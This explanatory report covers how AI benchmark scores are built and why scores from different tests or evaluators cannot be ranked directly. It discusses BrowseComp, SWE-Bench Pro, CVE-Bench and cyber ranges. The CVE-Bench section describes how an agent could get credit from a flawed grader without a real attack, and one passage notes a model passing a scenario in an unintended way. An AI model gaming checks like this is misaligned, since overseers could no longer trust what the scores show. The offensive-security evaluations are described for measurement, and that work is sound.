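# Comparing AI benchmark scores across different tests and between vendor-reported and independent evaluations

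## What a benchmark score is made of

A benchmark for AI models is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring a model's attempts at them. Developers usually publish a table of benchmark scores when they release a model, and researchers, customers and journalists use it to judge what the model can do and compare it with other models. Research organisations, government institutes and specialist firms also run many of the same tests. Each score depends on the tasks, the conditions under which the model attempted them and the method of counting, so scores don't share a common scale even though nearly all of them are percentages.

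A higher score on one test than on another doesn't by itself show greater skill. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch page for a family of models led by GPT-5.6 Sol, includes a table of Sol's scores. Sol scored 96.7% on capture-the-flag challenges (hacking puzzles in which the solver must recover a hidden string), 90.4% on BrowseComp, a test of web research, 64.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, and 33.7% on ExploitGym, where a model has to turn real software vulnerabilities into working exploits. The highest and lowest of these scores are both for hacking, so the highest one doesn't establish that hacking is Sol's best skill. The same problem arises when comparing models. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic credited its Claude Fable 5.2 with 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a software-engineering test. That is higher than Sol's 64.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, but it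 isn't grounds for ranking Fable above Sol, because the two scores come from different tests.

This report refers often to four kinds of test. OpenAI describes BrowseComp as a measure of how well an AI agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, can keep browsing the web until it finds hard-to-locate information. According to AIgazine, SWE-Bench Pro requires a model to solve real GitHub issues, which are faults and requests that programmers have filed against existing software. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can find and exploit real vulnerabilities in open-source web applications. A cyber range is an emulated computer network in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish.

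### The parts of a score

Suppose a benchmark has 50 office tasks. In one, the model gets a folder of 40 invoices, two of which have the same invoice number, and must write that number to a file. A published score of 62% on this benchmark would depend on the same seven things as any real score: the model and its settings, the task set, the harness, the compute budget, the number of attempts, the grader, and the rule that turns graded attempts into a percentage.

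A model's name does not fully identify what the evaluator tested. Developers update their models after launch, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that its figures for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from the values at launch. Most current models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers or acts. At low effort, a model working through a set of invoices might read only a few and guess. Safeguards can differ too. OpenAI ran its cyber tests of GPT-5.6 with reduced safeguards, so those scores are for a version that ordinary customers do not get. Even a minor setting can change a score substantially. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.4, it raised its reported score for an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, from 64.7% to 74.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer, because a new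 option preserved the original resolution of the images the model received.

The task set is often smaller than the benchmark's name implies. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports CVE-Bench results on 34 of the 40 challenges, because the company had trouble porting the rest to its own infrastructure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmark results, notes that OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested two earlier models. Missing tasks can change the score more in a small test. A model that solves 17 of 34 tasks scores 50%, but on the full 40 it could score anywhere from 42.5% to 57.5%. Many benchmarks also have named parts called splits, such as a public set and a private one, and a score on one split is not a score on the whole benchmark. The task set also includes the information supplied with each task. CVE-Bench has a "one-day" configuration,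 which describes the vulnerability to the model, and a "zero-day" configuration, which gives only a general description of the job. In the office benchmark, the zero-day prompt would be "find the duplicate" and the one-day prompt would be "find the duplicate among the March invoices".

A language model only produces output, so other software has to open the invoices, pass their contents to the model, carry out the commands it writes and decide when to end the run. This software, called the harness (or "scaffold" in many sources), consists of the prompts, tools, memory handling and stopping rules. The task is almost trivial if the harness lets the model run a short program to sort the invoice numbers, but it becomes a test of memory if the harness can only show one invoice at a time.

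Even a multiple-choice test needs a prompt and model settings. Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and found that each worded the prompt differently. Their default temperatures, which control the randomness of a model's output, ranged from 0 to 1. Such details seldom change the multiple-choice scores of strong recent models much. The harness matters far more for agents. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5.

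The compute budget is the set of limits on tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), turns, time, money and hardware for an attempt. With two minutes for forty invoices, a capable model may run out of time before it reaches the duplicate. Sol scored 33.7% on ExploitGym with a six-hour limit, and OpenAI measured 24.9% with a two-hour limit. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for developers, allowed GPT-5.4 up to 1,000 turns per challenge. Readers can't tell from the percentage alone how large the budget was.

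An attempt is one complete run of a model on one task; some sources call it a "rollout" or a "trial". Models behave somewhat differently from one attempt to the next, so a model that finds a duplicate invoice once may miss it the next time. Evaluators therefore commonly run several attempts at each task.

A grader then decides whether each attempt succeeded. One that compares exact text will reject "Invoice 4471" when the right answer is "4471", though a person would accept it. Coding benchmarks usually run a suite of software tests on the model's code. Other benchmarks use a second language model as the grader, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of that model can have a sizable effect. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists both a text-matching rule for multiple-choice questions and a language model that checks whether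 two answers are equivalent. Strict grading can push a score below chance. Epoch AI measured Yi-34B-Chat at 15% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options would earn 25%. The model had formatted answers incorrectly, and those answers scored nothing.

### From graded attempts to a percentage

Evaluators can turn the same record of successes and failures into very different scores. The plainest measure is pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt, often averaged over several attempts to steady the figure. Pass@k is the share of tasks it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a given task, and the attempts are independent, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

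1 − (1 − p)^k

If the model finds the duplicate invoice 30% of the time, its chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, even though it is no better at the task.

Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators estimate pass@k from a record of n attempts with c successes. The standard method comes from Chen and colleagues' *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). It takes every possible group of k attempts from the record and finds the share of groups with at least one success:

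1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Chen and colleagues showed that the obvious shortcut, putting the observed success rate into the simpler formula, gives estimates that are too low on average. Both formulas depend on independence, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses. If an agent keeps notes from a failed attempt and reads them before the next one, neither formula applies.

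OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 contains three counting rules within a few pages. For CVE-Bench the company reports pass@1 over three attempts, for capture-the-flag challenges pass@12 from sixteen attempts, and for its cyber range it counts a scenario as passed if any of sixteen attempts succeeds. A fourth rule, much stricter, appears in OpenAI's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the model's 62.5% on a spreadsheet benchmark is the share of questions it answered correctly on all five attempts. Here is what each kind of rule would do with two invented tasks, each with sixteen attempts on record:

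| Counting rule | Task solved in 1 of 16 attempts | Task solved in 12 of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1, averaged over all attempts | 6.25% | 75% |
| pass@12, by the standard estimate | 75% | 100% |
| Pass if any attempt succeeds | 100% | 100% |
| Pass only if every attempt succeeds | 0% | 0% |

The "any attempt" rule is reasonable when the question is whether a model can do something dangerous at all, since an attacker can try again. It is a poor measure of reliability, because a model that succeeds once by luck gets the same full score as one that succeeds consistently. OpenAI describes its capture-the-flag metric as pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", which leaves some doubt about whether the company used the standard estimate. If it picked the best twelve of sixteen attempts, the rule would be equivalent to "any attempt".

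The formula above also cannot convert a published pass@1 into a pass@k, because it holds for a single task and a published score is an average over many. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. The formula would have predicted about 96% within four if applied to the average. Sol evidently had little chance on many of the tasks it failed, so further attempts at those tasks added almost nothing to its score. In the extreme case, a model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half scores 50% however many attempts it gets.

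Scoring rules differ in what they count. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments, has a measure that gives partial credit. For a set of hacking challenges, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the success rate of whichever harness did best. Scores can also depend on how refusals are treated. OpenAI published its models' scores on one set of biology questions twice, once as measured and once with every refusal counted as a success. Two companies can also score the same benchmark differently. In a footnote to the GPT-5.6 table, OpenAI cautions that its results on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, are not comparable with those in Anthropic's system cards.

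### Same test, same conditions, same evaluator

A reader comparing two published scores needs to know whether they come from the same test, including the version, the split and the tasks actually run. The reader also needs to know who ran each evaluation and whether the conditions, such as the reasoning effort and the counting rule, were the same. Comparing models requires everything else to stay the same, unless the reader knows how any differences affect the scores.

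Few published comparisons are perfectly matched. In November 2026 OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 percentage points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on the partial-credit measure of Agents' Last Exam. IBTimes UK reports that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. The missing tasks probably do not overturn the result. If Fable had, hypothetically, averaged 50% on its 113 tasks, full marks on the other nine would have raised its score by only 3.7 points. The effect of the reasoning settings is harder to estimate. OpenAI ran Astra at "xhigh" and compared it with Fable at its maximum, but each company defines its own settings and there is no common unit for comparing them.

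A vendor-reported score is one that the model's developer measured and published, while an independent evaluation is run by someone else. The developer benefits commercially from a high score and chooses the test settings, but it also knows best how to get good results from its model. An outside evaluator usually tests every model the same way, which makes comparisons fairer but may understate what some models can do. An independent score can still be inaccurate, or measured under conditions that differ from those behind other scores.

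The distinction between vendor-reported and independent scores applies to each number separately, because a vendor's page can include both. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 table lists the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests from an independent firm, next to results from OpenAI's internal benchmarks. Its system cards also include findings from Irregular, another outside firm. On the day OpenAI announced Astra's lead on Agents' Last Exam, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed Astra second, behind Claude Fable 5.2. The two rankings are based on different tasks, so they don't contradict each other and aren't evidence of exaggeration.

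GPT-5.5's results on cyber ranges differ on all three counts. OpenAI reported a pass rate of 93.33%, or 14 of 15 scenarios. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the same model on its own range, a simulated 32-step intrusion into a corporate network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts. The two evaluations used different networks and different scoring rules, and under OpenAI's rule, two successes in ten attempts would have counted as a pass on the institute's range. The gap between 93% and 20% is therefore not evidence that OpenAI's result failed to hold up under independent testing.

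## What BrowseComp, SWE-Bench Pro, CVE-Bench and cyber ranges measure

BrowseComp, SWE-Bench Pro and CVE-Bench are specific benchmarks, each with its own list of tasks. "Cyber range" is a general term, and several organisations have built ranges that share little besides the name.

### BrowseComp

OpenAI published BrowseComp in April 2025. Its 1,266 questions cover subjects such as entertainment, science, history, politics and geography, and each has a short answer that is hard to find but easy to check. A typical question gives a set of clues and asks for the person, work or place that fits all of them. An invented example is "Which novelist trained as a pharmacist, grew up in a port town and published a single book, under a pen name, in the 1970s?" There is no obvious search to run because each clue fits many people, but anyone who already has the name can confirm the clues in a few minutes.

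Human "trainers" wrote BrowseComp's questions. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the benchmark's developers confirmed that the models of the time could not solve them, including ChatGPT with and without browsing and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research. Those models scored low partly because OpenAI chose questions they could not solve. The questions were not selected this way against later models, so comparing the two groups somewhat overstates how much models have improved.

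An attempt succeeds if the final answer matches the reference answer, and the score is the share of questions the model gets right. A model that narrows the search to two novelists and picks the wrong one gets no credit for that question.

People find the questions hard too. In the paper that introduced BrowseComp, OpenAI reported that people solved about 29% of the questions. They could give up on a question after two hours, and solved many in less time. A specialist with a week would presumably do better. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of how search agents arrive at their answers, used BrowseComp to screen its question writers. Candidates tried ten questions, could give up on a question only after two hours, and qualified if they solved two.

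Human baselines on related tests come with tighter limits. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a separate benchmark on Korean topics, gave four native speakers a sample of 60 questions, with one attempt and 30 minutes per question. They found no answer to 44, so they got at most 16 (27%) right. GPT-5.5 answered 26 of the same 60 correctly, but its answers came from an earlier run of the whole benchmark. The researchers also caution that their human figures don't cover people with unlimited time, specialised tools or help from others. A claim that a model "beats humans" at this kind of test should include the time limit.

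BrowseComp scores also mix two abilities, recalling facts and searching for them. *LiveBrowseComp* tested several models on the questions without any tools. MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% right from memory within four attempts, and search tools added 28.5 points, for a total of 73.0%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 20.4% from memory, and tools added 49.4 points, for a total of 69.8%. A table of final scores would put MiniMax slightly ahead, although DeepSeek gained far more from searching. Memory can raise a score even if no BrowseComp answers have leaked, because a model with broad general knowledge can guess a likely answer and then use the web to confirm it.

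In a second experiment, the researchers gave six models a search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer. The models' average score fell to 6.2%, from 26.1% without a search tool. With the tool, they evidently missed questions they could have answered correctly without it. The drop was probably larger because some of the remaining documents were relevant enough to mislead them.

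The researchers then wrote 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the 90 days before they built the test. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, scores were roughly 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and the models ranked in a different order. Human searchers needed about the same effort on both tests, so the lower scores are unlikely to be due to harder questions. This is fairly good evidence that a BrowseComp score reflects what a model already knows as well as how well it searches. The score is therefore a weaker guide to how well a model can research last month's events than its description suggests.

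BrowseComp has no public and private splits, but researchers often run only part of it to save money. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* introduced BrowseComp-Small, with 60 questions for development and 60 for validation. *BrowseMaster* (2025) used 200 randomly chosen questions and graded the answers with a small language model, xVerify-9B. Its result may be labeled "BrowseComp" and listed beside scores that used all 1,266 questions and a different grader.

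Several other tests have names similar to BrowseComp, but their scores are not BrowseComp scores. BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart. BrowseComp-Plus comes with a library of documents labelled by whether they support the answer, and the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes it as separating reasoning from retrieval. *BrowseComp-V³* (2026) has 300 questions that involve images, and its human baseline comes from people with PhD-level expertise who had up to 30 minutes per question.

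### SWE-Bench Pro

Each SWE-Bench Pro task comes from the history of a real program. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, looked for pairs of consecutive versions in which the second fixed a bug or added a feature. The model gets the earlier version and a description of the required change, and must write a patch (a set of edits to the code). The team excluded changes of ten lines or fewer. The reference solutions average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, whereas 161 of the 500 problems in the older SWE-bench Verified need only one or two lines.

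One task comes from Open Library, an Internet Archive project that aims to create a web page for every book. Its import program got details such as titles and authors mainly from Amazon and one other database, and the model has to add Google Books as a fallback. One of the listed requirements is that the program must log a warning and skip the entry if a search for a single ISBN returns several books.

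Two groups of tests decide whether the patch succeeds. The first group fails on the original code and must pass after the model's changes, which shows that the fix or new feature works. The second group passes on the original code and must still pass afterward, which shows that the patch has not broken anything those tests cover. A patch that adds Google Books perfectly but breaks the Amazon import counts as a failure. Scale Labs' results page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, defines the resolve rate as the share of tasks that meet both conditions.

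When Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and the list of function names that the tests expect, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Some of this drop does not reflect worse programming, because the tests reject a sound solution that uses a different function name. The standard version avoids much of this problem by telling the model exactly what to build. Its scores therefore measure how well a model carries out a detailed specification, and are weaker evidence of its ability to work out what a user's vague complaint requires.

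The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 code repositories, in three splits:

- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories. Anyone can download and run it.
- The private set, which the paper calls the commercial set, has 276 tasks from 18 codebases that belong to start-up companies. Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, publishes results but keeps the code private.
- The held-out set has 858 tasks from another 12 open-source repositories. Scale AI keeps these tasks to itself and does not plan to publish results for them on its leaderboards.

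All the open-source repositories have copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this legal requirement to discourage AI companies from training on the code, but companies can still copy it into a training set. The private set is better protected because its code was never public.

Early models did worse on the private set. The table compares the paper's private scores with the public scores it reports for runs capped at 50 turns and $2:

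| Model | Public set | Private set | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |

The paper also gives Claude Sonnet 4 a public score of 42.7%, from a run without the $2 cap. Comparing that score with the model's 9.1% on private code gives a drop of 33.6 points, but 25.1 of those points come from the difference between the two public runs.

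Even the matched figures don't show why the models did worse. The models may have seen some of the public code in training, the start-ups' code may be harder to work with, or both. Scale Labs treats the private results as a more realistic measure of how well models cope with unfamiliar code, while the paper stresses the difficulty of navigating enterprise software. The held-out set would help to separate these explanations, because its tasks resemble the public ones but nobody outside the company has them. A model that did much worse on the held-out set than on the public set would probably have benefited from exposure to the public tasks.

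Outside developers can run only the public set themselves, so a "SWE-Bench Pro" score announced by a company normally refers to those 731 tasks. Scores on that set have risen considerably since the first results. The Scale Labs leaderboard lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 61.5%, though with a different harness and looser limits than those used for the table above.

Scale AI also removed some unit tests in February 2026, according to *SWE-Bench Pro*, its repository for the benchmark's code. Some were out of date, including tests that only worked if the year was 2025, and others had been included by mistake. Removing a test can only help a patch pass, so scores from before the change may be slightly too low to compare with later ones.

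Deng and colleagues estimate that the SWE-Bench Pro tasks could take a professional software engineer hours or days, but they did not measure how well people do, so there is no human success rate to compare with a model's. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes a different benchmark with a similar name, SWE-Bench ProMax. Its 170 tasks require a model to reorganise code without changing what it does.

### CVE-Bench

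CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue of known software flaws. In *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) selected 40 entries from a six-week period in May and June 2024. All are in free, open-source web applications and have a severity score of at least 9.0 out of 10. Twelve affect content-management software, which runs many ordinary websites, and seven affect AI applications.

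For each flaw, the researchers built a working copy of the vulnerable application in an isolated environment and confirmed that an attack on it was possible. This took 5 to 24 hours of work per flaw. That figure is the closest thing the benchmark has to a human baseline, but it includes time spent setting up the software, and the researchers knew which flaw they were looking for.

The model succeeds if it causes any of eight outcomes, such as making the application unavailable, reading protected data or logging in as the administrator without permission. A program in the test environment checks for these outcomes. An attack that has only some other harmful effect counts as a failure, a limitation Zhu and colleagues acknowledge.

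The only difference between CVE-Bench's one-day and zero-day settings is that the model gets a description of the flaw in the one-day setting. Every flaw in the benchmark has been public since 2024, so a zero-day score doesn't show that a model can find previously unknown flaws.

The one-day setting should be easier because it gives agents a description of the flaw, and it was easier for most agents in the first experiments. But AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent harness, did better without the descriptions when given five attempts. The researchers found that it sometimes came across an easier flaw in the same application, whereas the description steered it towards a harder one. The grader accepts either flaw, so a CVE-Bench score is the share of applications that a model compromised, not necessarily through the listed flaw.

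The first published success rates are hard to use as a baseline for measuring progress because the reported figures conflict. The paper's introduction gives 13% as the best one-day result with five attempts, but its results section gives 13% for the zero-day setting and 25% for the one-day setting. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which collects published CVE-Bench results, lists lower figures for the original one-day experiments. It also says that its table is not a controlled leaderboard, because the results come from different protocols.

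#### What changed in version 2.0

The grader in the first version of CVE-Bench could be fooled. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) describes two main repairs, both of which make it harder to claim success without a real attack.

The first repair affects three tasks. One of the eight outcomes requires the agent to make the vulnerable application contact an outside server. The original grader only checked whether something had contacted that server, so an agent could contact it directly and get credit without attacking the application. The new grader accepts contact only from the application. Success rates fell by up to 10%.

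The second affects nine tasks in which the agent must extract information from a database. The original grader checked for a trace in the database's log, but the trace could appear even when the attack had no effect. The new grader requires the agent to produce data from a particular place in the database. Success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

A reader can't convert a version 1.0 score into a version 2.0 score by subtracting 32.5 percentage points. Nine tasks make up 22.5% of a 40-task benchmark, so changes to nine tasks alone cannot lower the overall score by that much. The figure is presumably a relative fall, or a fall within a smaller group of tasks. The effect would also differ between models, because only those that had benefited from the loopholes would lose points.

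Version 2.0 also fixed smaller problems in three tasks. Two had counted a failed login as a success, and the third had let agents reach an administrator's page without a password. It also changed how the benchmark handles the secret strings that agents must retrieve. These used to be stored in the published code, where they might have ended up in a future model's training data, and the software now generates them for each run. *CyberEvolver* used a later release, version 2.1.0.

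#### How OpenAI runs it

OpenAI still used version 1.0 of CVE-Bench for its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April. It ran 34 of the 40 tasks in the zero-day setting, without showing the model the application's source code, and reported pass@1 over three attempts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), published the previous December, matches the later card in at least these respects.

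Some of these choices make the test harder. Real attackers can read the code of an open-source application, but a model without that access has to probe it from outside. Other choices may make the test easier, since the version 1.0 grader could give credit for attacks that had not worked. Readers can't tell from the published score how much each choice affected it, or whether the grader's loopholes remained after OpenAI moved the benchmark to its own systems. A score from the *CyberEvolver* version would not be comparable with OpenAI's, even for the same model.

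OpenAI says it uses CVE-Bench to measure consistency because its security experts consider these flaws relatively straightforward. That is a good reason to report pass@1, because a model that needs many attempts would be more likely to be noticed in a real attack. OpenAI also notes that web applications are only one kind of target and that flaws in operating systems tend to have a wider impact.

OpenAI's later documents present results in different ways. The company kept CVE-Bench and its cyber range in the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant. In the card for GPT-5.6, it replaced single scores with curves that show how performance changes with reasoning effort, so a reader who wants one number has to choose a point on the curve. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber in August 2026, it compared the model with its predecessors on ExploitGym, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses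 security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that safety scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with its own, because graders and datasets change. That warning is about safety tests, but the CVE-Bench revisions show why it also applies to cyber tests.

### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is closer to a real intrusion than a single puzzle or web application because the model has to plan an attack and link several steps together. OpenAI's own range is still easier to attack than a well-protected real network because, as OpenAI acknowledges, it lacks defenders, monitoring and much of the irrelevant clutter that builds up on real machines.

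Each organisation designs its own network, so there is no standard cyber-range score. An organisation's range can also change over time. OpenAI's had two scenarios when the company introduced it in April 2025, five that August, eleven by December and fifteen in the GPT-5.5 card. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2-Codex had passed 8 of 11 scenarios, or 72.7%. The GPT-5.5 card lists the same model at 53.33%, which is 8 of 15. The simplest explanation is that it failed all four added scenarios. Its earlier score is close to the 73.33% that GPT-5.4 achieved on the larger range, but OpenAI's figures for the same 15 scenarios put the two models 20 points apart.

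#### The effect of "any of 16"

Under OpenAI's rule, one success in sixteen attempts is enough to pass a scenario. Suppose a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten on average. By the formula given earlier for independent attempts, its chance of passing is

1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 0.815

or about 81%. The same calculation for other success rates gives:

| Chance of success in one attempt | Chance of passing the scenario |
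|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 2% | 28% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 25% | 99% |

A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt on each of the fifteen scenarios would have an expected score of 81% under this rule and 10% under pass@1.

The rule can also give equally capable models different results. If two models each have a 10% chance of success per attempt, one will pass a scenario and the other fail it about 30% of the time. In OpenAI's results, GPT-5.4 failed a scenario called Firewall Evasion that the older GPT-5.3-Codex had passed. That might reflect a real weakness, but one pass and one fail aren't enough to establish it.

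A model can pass a scenario without solving the problem its designers had in mind. GPT-5.2-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's Leaked Token scenario, and it did so in a way the designers had not intended. Counting that pass is reasonable in a test of what an attacker might achieve, but the scenario's description is then a less reliable guide to the skill the model used.

#### Complete runs and average success

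The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a different measure for its 32-step simulation of an attack on a corporate network. It counts how many of ten attempts reach the end, so an attempt that stops at step 31 counts the same as one that stops at step 1. A model can therefore have a low completion rate even if it is very good at the individual steps. For example, a model that got each step right 95% of the time and couldn't retry would complete all 32 in only about 19% of attempts. Real agents can often retry a failed step, so this calculation is only an illustration.

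The institute estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card reports that the model completed it in one of ten attempts, whereas Digital Watch's figure, given earlier, was two of ten. With only ten attempts, one extra success can double the rate. The institute also notes that its ranges omit many features of real networks, including defensive tools.

Irregular publishes two measures for CyScenarioBench, its own set of multi-stage scenarios. The first is the share of challenges that a model solved at least once, and the second is an average success rate, which takes account of how often the model's attempts succeeded. In the GPT-5.5 card, the model solved 7 of 11 challenges (64%) and had an average success rate of 26%. If Irregular averaged over all eleven challenges, including the four that GPT-5.5 never solved, the model's success rate on the other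 seven was about 41%.

The two measures can give different impressions of progress. GPT-5.4 solved 5 of the 11 challenges, with an average success rate of 9%. GPT-5.5 solved two more challenges, while its average success rate nearly tripled. A developer could emphasise or play down the change by choosing which of these accurate figures to quote.

The set of challenges, or at least the part that Irregular reports on, has since changed size. Irregular gives GPT-5.6 Sol's result as 7 of 11 scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of 10, with an average success rate of 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. The averages are safer to compare than the scenario counts, because they appear in the same assessment and the counts have different denominators. If the missing scenario was one that Sol had failed, Sol's share would rise from 64% to 70% without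 any change in the model.

The main features of the four kinds of test are below, with separate rows for the two cyber ranges.

| Test | Tasks | What counts as success | Usual score | Versions and splits | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 1,266 web-research questions | Final answer matches the reference answer | Share of questions answered correctly | No official splits; some researchers run smaller samples | About 29% solved; people could give up on a question after two hours |
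| SWE-Bench Pro | 1,865 changes to real programs | New tests pass and old tests still pass | Resolve rate (pass@1) | 731 public, 276 private and 858 held-out tasks; Scale AI removed some unit tests in 2026 | None; estimated at hours to days per task |
| CVE-Bench | 40 flaws in web applications | Any one of eight outcomes | Success rate, with one or more attempts | Versions 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1.0; zero-day and one-day settings | None; researchers took 5 to 24 hours to set up and reproduce each flaw |
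| OpenAI's cyber range | 15 scenarios in the GPT-5.5 card | At least one of 16 attempts reaches the objective | Share of scenarios passed | Grew from 2 scenarios to 15 in a year | None in the GPT-5.5 card |
| UK AISI's corporate-network range | One 32-step attack | The model completes the whole attack | Complete runs out of 10 | One of several ranges at the institute | None; estimated at 20 hours for an expert |

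## Why percentages from different tests cannot be ranked

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of the 197 challenges in FrontierCyber (about 10%) and 7 of the 11 scenarios in CyScenarioBench (about 64%). Irregular built both benchmarks and ran both tests on the same model, so the gap comes mainly from differences in what the tasks require, how hard they are and what counts as a success.

### Skills and difficulty

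BrowseComp and SWE-Bench Pro test different skills, and a model can improve at one but not the other. A model's percentages on the two tests also don't show which skill is stronger. A student who scores 90% in geography and 65% in physics may be stronger in physics if the geography exam was easy.

The people who build a benchmark decide how hard it is. OpenAI's older set of hacking challenges had become too easy, so for GPT-5.6 OpenAI chose 63 public challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved, even with a lot of compute. Sol scored 96.7% on them. That is a real advance over GPT-5.3-Codex, but the same model could have scored much lower on a harder selection.

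HealthBench grades a model's replies in conversations about health and comes in several versions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 95.6 out of 100 on HealthBench Consensus, 56.5 on the main benchmark and 31.5 on HealthBench Hard. All three scores are for the same model in the same field, and OpenAI could accurately quote any of them.

A difference in difficulty alone can make it misleading to compare percentages from two tests. In an invented example, test A has 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, and test B has 20 easy tasks and 80 hard ones. A strong model solves every easy task and a quarter of the hard ones, while a weak model solves every easy task but no hard ones. The weak model therefore scores 80% on test A, and the strong model scores 40% on test B.

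| Model | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 80 + 5 = 85% | 20 + 20 = 40% |
| Weak model | 80 + 0 = 80% | 20 + 0 = 20% |

Suppose a weak model scores 80% on test A and a strong model scores 40% on test B, though the strong model does better than the weak one on both tests. Anyone who saw only those two scores would pick the weaker one.

The size of the strong model's lead also depends on the mix of tasks. If h is the share of hard tasks, the strong model scores 1 − 0.75h and the weak model scores 1 − h, so the lead is

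0.25h

or 5 points on A and 20 points on B. The two models are equally far apart in ability in both cases. Statistical linking can sometimes place two tests on one scale, but it needs results that connect them, such as scores for the same models on both.

### What a point is worth

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used seven benchmarks that defined success in several ways. Success meant a patch that passed the unit tests on SWE-Bench Pro, a captured flag on a set of hacking challenges, and an answer that a second language model accepted on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. HealthBench gave partial credit. Another benchmark was a single task, UK AISI's 32-step attack on a corporate network, scored by the percentage of steps completed. A model that averaged 24 steps and finished one attempt in ten would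 score 75% by that measure, but 10% if only complete runs counted.

The scoring rule can change the ranking of models even on a single test. Longer replies can score higher on HealthBench, so OpenAI now adjusts the scores for length. Among the five models in the GPT-5.5 card, GPT-5.1 had the highest score before the adjustment (64.2) and the lowest after it (50.9).

The same low score can mean different things on different tests. One of OpenAI's biology tests offers four answers per question, so guessing would earn about 25%. On its virology test, the model must pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten, so guessing would earn very little. A score of 30% would be close to chance on the four-answer test, but on the virology test it would nearly match the 30.8% scored by an expert at the 78th percentile.

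Even within one test, a percentage point does not represent a fixed amount of improvement. Suppose that ten of the 50 office tasks described earlier involve scanned documents. A model that learns to read scans could gain 20 points from that one skill. A large improvement in planning might let it solve only two more tasks, adding 4 points. Neither gain measures how much the model has improved in general, because both depend on how many tasks the benchmark includes for each skill.

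On some of the code repositories in SWE-Bench Pro, Deng and colleagues found that every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, while on others certain models solved more than half. A different mix of repositories would have given the same models different scores. A gain in score can come from solving new tasks or from solving the same tasks more reliably. On a test of 100 tasks, a five-point rise in pass@1 could mean that a model now always solves five tasks it used to fail, or that it now always solves ten tasks it used to solve half the time.

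A score is the percentage of a particular list of tasks that a model solved. A model that scores 40% therefore isn't twice as capable as one that scores 20%, and a model that scores 50% isn't halfway to doing a programmer's job.

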